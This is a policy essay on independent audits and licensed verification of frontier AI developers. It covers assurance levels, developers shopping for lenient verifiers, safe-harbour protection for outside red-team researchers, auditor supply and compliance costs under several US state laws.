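Even under good working conditions, auditors can offer different degrees of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show readers how much an auditor has checked. As the level rises, the auditor relies less on information from the company, and the audit widens from mainly one system to the whole organisation.

Suppose a developer claims that only 40 named employees can copy its most capable model.

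- At a low level, the auditor reads the security policy, checks the list of 40 people and interviews the head of security. The fair conclusion is that the policy is sound if the company's information is complete.
- At a middle level, the auditor also inspects access records and talks to engineers. It might discover that a backup system, which nobody had mentioned, lets another 15 people copy the model.
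- At the highest level, the auditor gathers enough evidence of its own to rule out a serious deception, such as a second copy on computers missing from the company's records.

Any of these audits could produce a report headlined "no problems found". A customer who read only the headline might trust a low-level audit far too much, so the report should state the audit's level beside its conclusion.

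Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, which would give auditors more access to private information and make them less reliant on the company's statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so nobody can honestly certify today that a frontier developer is hiding nothing important, regardless of what a law or contract calls the audit.

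The Illinois law doesn't mention levels. Its access rules could support something like AAL-2, but a cautious developer and an undemanding auditor could settle for much less. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed, so an expert reader could probably estimate the audit's level.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 Astra's successor a month after Astra. An annual audit completed between the two releases might still have been accurate about the company's management but wrong about its latest model.

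### How a licensed verifier would work

An independent verification organisation is a private body that the state licenses or otherwise approves to assess AI systems. Approving private bodies could be faster than building a large government inspectorate, and the state could withdraw approval from any that did poor work.

Connecticut passed a pilot in May 2026 that can approve up to five such bodies. Companies that pass an assessment may be able to use it as supporting evidence in civil cases. An Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence that the state could revoke if a body lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Virginia has only ordered a study of whether the idea is useful.

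*Key Institutional Considerations* offers the most detailed design. Before testing, the verifier would record a plan stating the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence required. A public or standalone oversight body would check that the requests for information were proportionate. A developer that objected to a request would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitrator could make a binding decision. Similarly, EU law already lets large online platforms propose alternative data when researchers request access.

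After testing, the developer could dispute the findings or fix the problem, and the verifier would retest. The company and the oversight body would get the full report, while the public would get a structured statement of the result and its limits. The finding would apply only to the version and use the verifier had examined. For example, a pass for a model that drafts emails would not cover using the same model to screen job applicants.

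This last rule reflects the paper's main criticism of current laws, which is that they concentrate on catastrophic risks at a few companies. Hospitals and employers that use AI also need evidence about how it works in their own setting, and they rarely have the developer's private information. The criticism is fair, but a verifier that covered both catastrophic risks and everyday uses would need very different staff for each. Licensing separate specialists might be better than expecting one body to judge both a bioweapons test and a recruitment tool.

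The design would also be expensive to set up because it needs an oversight body, an arbitrator, panels for technical disputes and a fund administrator, few of which exist. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that could seek verification work, though the proposal would also impose considerable burdens on verifiers.

A failed assessment also needs a consequence. The paper describes a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. That threshold may be too high to be useful, because evaluators often find serious weaknesses without being able to show that a catastrophe is imminent.

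### Shopping for the most lenient verifier

A developer that can choose among licensed verifiers can look for the one most likely to approve its model, so having more verifiers could make the public less safe.

Suppose a model deserves to fail, and each verifier has a 20% chance of passing it by mistake. If their mistakes are independent and the developer can try several in private, the chance of getting at least one pass after *k* attempts is

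1 − 0.8ᵏ

If each verifier independently has a 20% chance of passing a model, a developer that tries three verifiers has about a 49% chance of getting at least one pass, and a developer that tries five has about a 67% chance. If the developer had to publish all five results, the chance that every verifier would pass the model would be 0.03%. Varied evaluators are useful when everyone can see where they disagree, but they become a hazard if the developer can choose which opinion to show.

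A developer may not need several attempts to pass if it already knows which verifier is lenient. If five licensed verifiers would wrongly pass the same model 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the time, a developer that chose one at random would have a 17% chance of a wrongful pass, but one that chose the most lenient would have a 40% chance. Removing that verifier's licence would cut the developer's best chance to 20%, while reducing the strictest verifier's error rate from 5% to 1% would not change it. A licensing body should therefore focus most of its effort on the weakest verifiers.

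A developer's temptation to shop for a lenient evaluator depends on how much a pass is worth. Suppose a developer faces a $1 billion lawsuit that it has a 50% chance of losing. If a certificate created a presumption in its favour and lowered that chance to 20%, the certificate would save it $300 million on average. If the certificate were only one piece of evidence and lowered the chance to 45%, it would save $50 million on average. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why California was probably right to drop the presumption from SB 813. The presumption would have been especially risky under the first draft, which, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have had licence applicants audit their own independence from industry.

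Passing an audit helps a developer less in court under Illinois law, but the law has a different weakness. The developer must publish the audit within 30 days of receiving the report, but the audit provision doesn't require it to announce that it dismissed an auditor before the report was finished. A developer that heard bad news in a progress meeting could end the contract and hire someone else, and the first auditor would probably be bound by a confidentiality agreement.

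Financial regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. When an American public company changes its auditor, it has to tell investors promptly and disclose certain disagreements with the former auditor. AI laws could easily copy this rule. The Oxford memo's idea of registering evaluations in advance would also help expose abandoned audits.

Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to discourage companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Such a body would need to see the verifiers' working papers and have some tests repeated, because a high pass rate could mean either that a verifier is lenient or that its clients are careful.

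### Legal protection for uninvited researchers

A developer can't get a lenient result as easily by choosing its evaluators if other people can test the same model. Many researchers could test released models, but testing safeguards often means asking for forbidden material, which can break the developer's terms of use and get the researcher's account suspended. The developer might also threaten to sue, perhaps under laws against computer intrusion.

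A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or otherwise penalise people who follow certain rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed one with two parts. The legal part would protect good-faith research from lawsuits, and the technical part would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Legal protection alone isn't enough because researchers also need access to finish a study.

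Suppose a university team in Nairobi suspects that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili. At present, the team might avoid the most revealing questions or drop the project to protect the university's account. With a safe harbour, the team could register the study, test the chatbot, report any problems to the developer and publish after a fixed delay, all without a contract or personal connection with the company. This could bring in languages, disciplines and outlooks that the small group of invited evaluators lacks.

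The EU Code already contains a similar protection for approved outside evaluators. Signatories promise not to retaliate against them for testing a model or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing private data. The developer normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. But the developer decides which applications for special access to accept, so evaluators it has approved are better protected than those it hasn't.

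Developers can reasonably object that criminals would claim to be researchers. A promise that protected anyone who asked for bioweapon instructions "for a study" would be reckless. Brundage and colleagues therefore favour targeted protection that depends on following established best practices and still leaves injured people someone to sue. For the most dangerous subjects, a researcher could register in advance and stop each test once the model begins to answer, before it gives the full instructions.

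Legal protection for evaluators can also be too broad. The Great American AI Act draft would give licensed verifiers immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would stop a developer from punishing an honest critic in court, but it would also shield a verifier that carelessly approved a dangerous model. Uninvited researchers need protection more, because they have less money for lawyers and issue no certificates that others rely on.

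A safe harbour would mainly help outsiders who already check released products to do so more broadly and less timidly. It wouldn't give them access to unreleased models, versions without safeguards or internal records. It is probably the cheapest of these reforms because it requires no new institution.

### Whether there are enough auditors

Malackowski and Malackowski argue that Illinois requires an audit by a profession that does not exist. They have a point, because an auditor needs experience in both AI safety and auditing, which few people have.

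A rough calculation suggests the problem is manageable for the Illinois law alone. If eight developers qualify and each audit takes ten people three months, the audits would take 20 person-years of work each year, or 40 if a federal law required two audits. A field of a few hundred specialists could supply this, especially with help from accounting firms. But the audit duty begins on the same day for every developer that already qualifies. If all eight audits fell in the same quarter, they would occupy 80 people at once, many of whom would also be needed to test new models.

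Strict conflict-of-interest rules on past employment could further shrink the supply of qualified evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations* cites research that found heavy overlap between these evaluators and the developers' own staff and contractors.

Illinois lets an auditor contract with technical experts, so an accounting firm could lead the audit and bring in specialists. But the firm might put its best-known partner's name on the report and give the specialists too little time. A system that covered ordinary businesses as well as frontier developers would need thousands of trained people, and subcontracting could not supply them by 2028.

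### Whether audits would become routine box-checking

Brundage and colleagues list reliance on checklists among the main dangers for frontier AI auditing. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a safety committee met four times without asking whether it changed anything. Checklists are attractive because they are cheap, easy to defend in court and unlikely to cause a dispute with the client.

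Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors' quality. She said a registry without such standards would encourage inconsistent audits and distrust. Customers could mistake registration for approval, even though the state must publish a disclaimer.

Waiting for mature standards before starting audits could delay those standards, since auditors usually learn what a good standard requires by doing audits. A reasonable compromise would be to specify the questions auditors must answer and let them choose the methods. The Illinois law does some of this by requiring an assessment of internal controls and an explanation of each material deviation. It would be stronger if auditors also had to pick a few of the developer's claims at random and test them directly, because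 a developer can't prepare for questions it learns about that day as easily as it can for a checklist.

### Whether the rules would protect existing firms

Compliance costs burden small companies most. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, warned that AI audits are expensive and the field is still developing, according to the Assembly committee's analysis of AB 1405. Illinois largely avoids this problem for developers by setting a revenue threshold. For a company that had just crossed it, a $5 million audit would take 1% of annual revenue, which is noticeable but unlikely to threaten the company's survival.

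Registration fees may burden small evaluators more than large ones. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites an estimate that an earlier version of the registry would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law lets the agency set fees up to the reasonable cost of running the registry. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full estimate, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. With 500 auditors, each would pay $10,000 to $20,000. A large accounting firm could easily pay either amount, but the higher one could keep out a new nonprofit with five staff.

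Licensed accounting firms would have another advantage, because they can satisfy AB 1405's rules on independence and reporting largely by following their profession's existing standards. This avoids duplication but puts teams of virologists or hackers at a disadvantage. California could reduce the imbalance by charging fees in proportion to an auditor's revenue and offering a limited registration for specialists who assess only one kind of risk.
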